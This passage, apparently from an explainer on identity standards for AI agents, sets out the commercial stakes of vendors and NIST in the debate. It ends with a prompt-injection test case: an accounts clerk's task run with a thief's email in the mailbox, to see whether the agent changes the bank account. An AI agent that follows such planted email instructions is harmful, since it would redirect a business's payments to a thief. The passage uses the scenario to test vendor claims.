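Both sides have money at stake. Amazon and Okta, which employ some of the IETF draft's authors, sell products built on existing standards and benefit if customers keep using those standards. Hushmesh and Block Vector promote their own alternatives, and SpruceID sells infrastructure for digital credentials. Cisco, whose article lists four capabilities that traditional identity systems lack, sells identity products. A commenter from Atsign who agreed with NIST called the problems "old IAM problems wearing new clothes" (IAM is identity and access management), then described how Atsign's product solves them.

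NIST sells no products, although it works with vendors to build its examples from commercial technology. Vendors often understand these systems best, so their interests are a reason to test their claims rather than dismiss them. The manufacturer could ask each vendor to run the accounts clerk's task with the thief's email in the mailbox and see whether the bank account changes.
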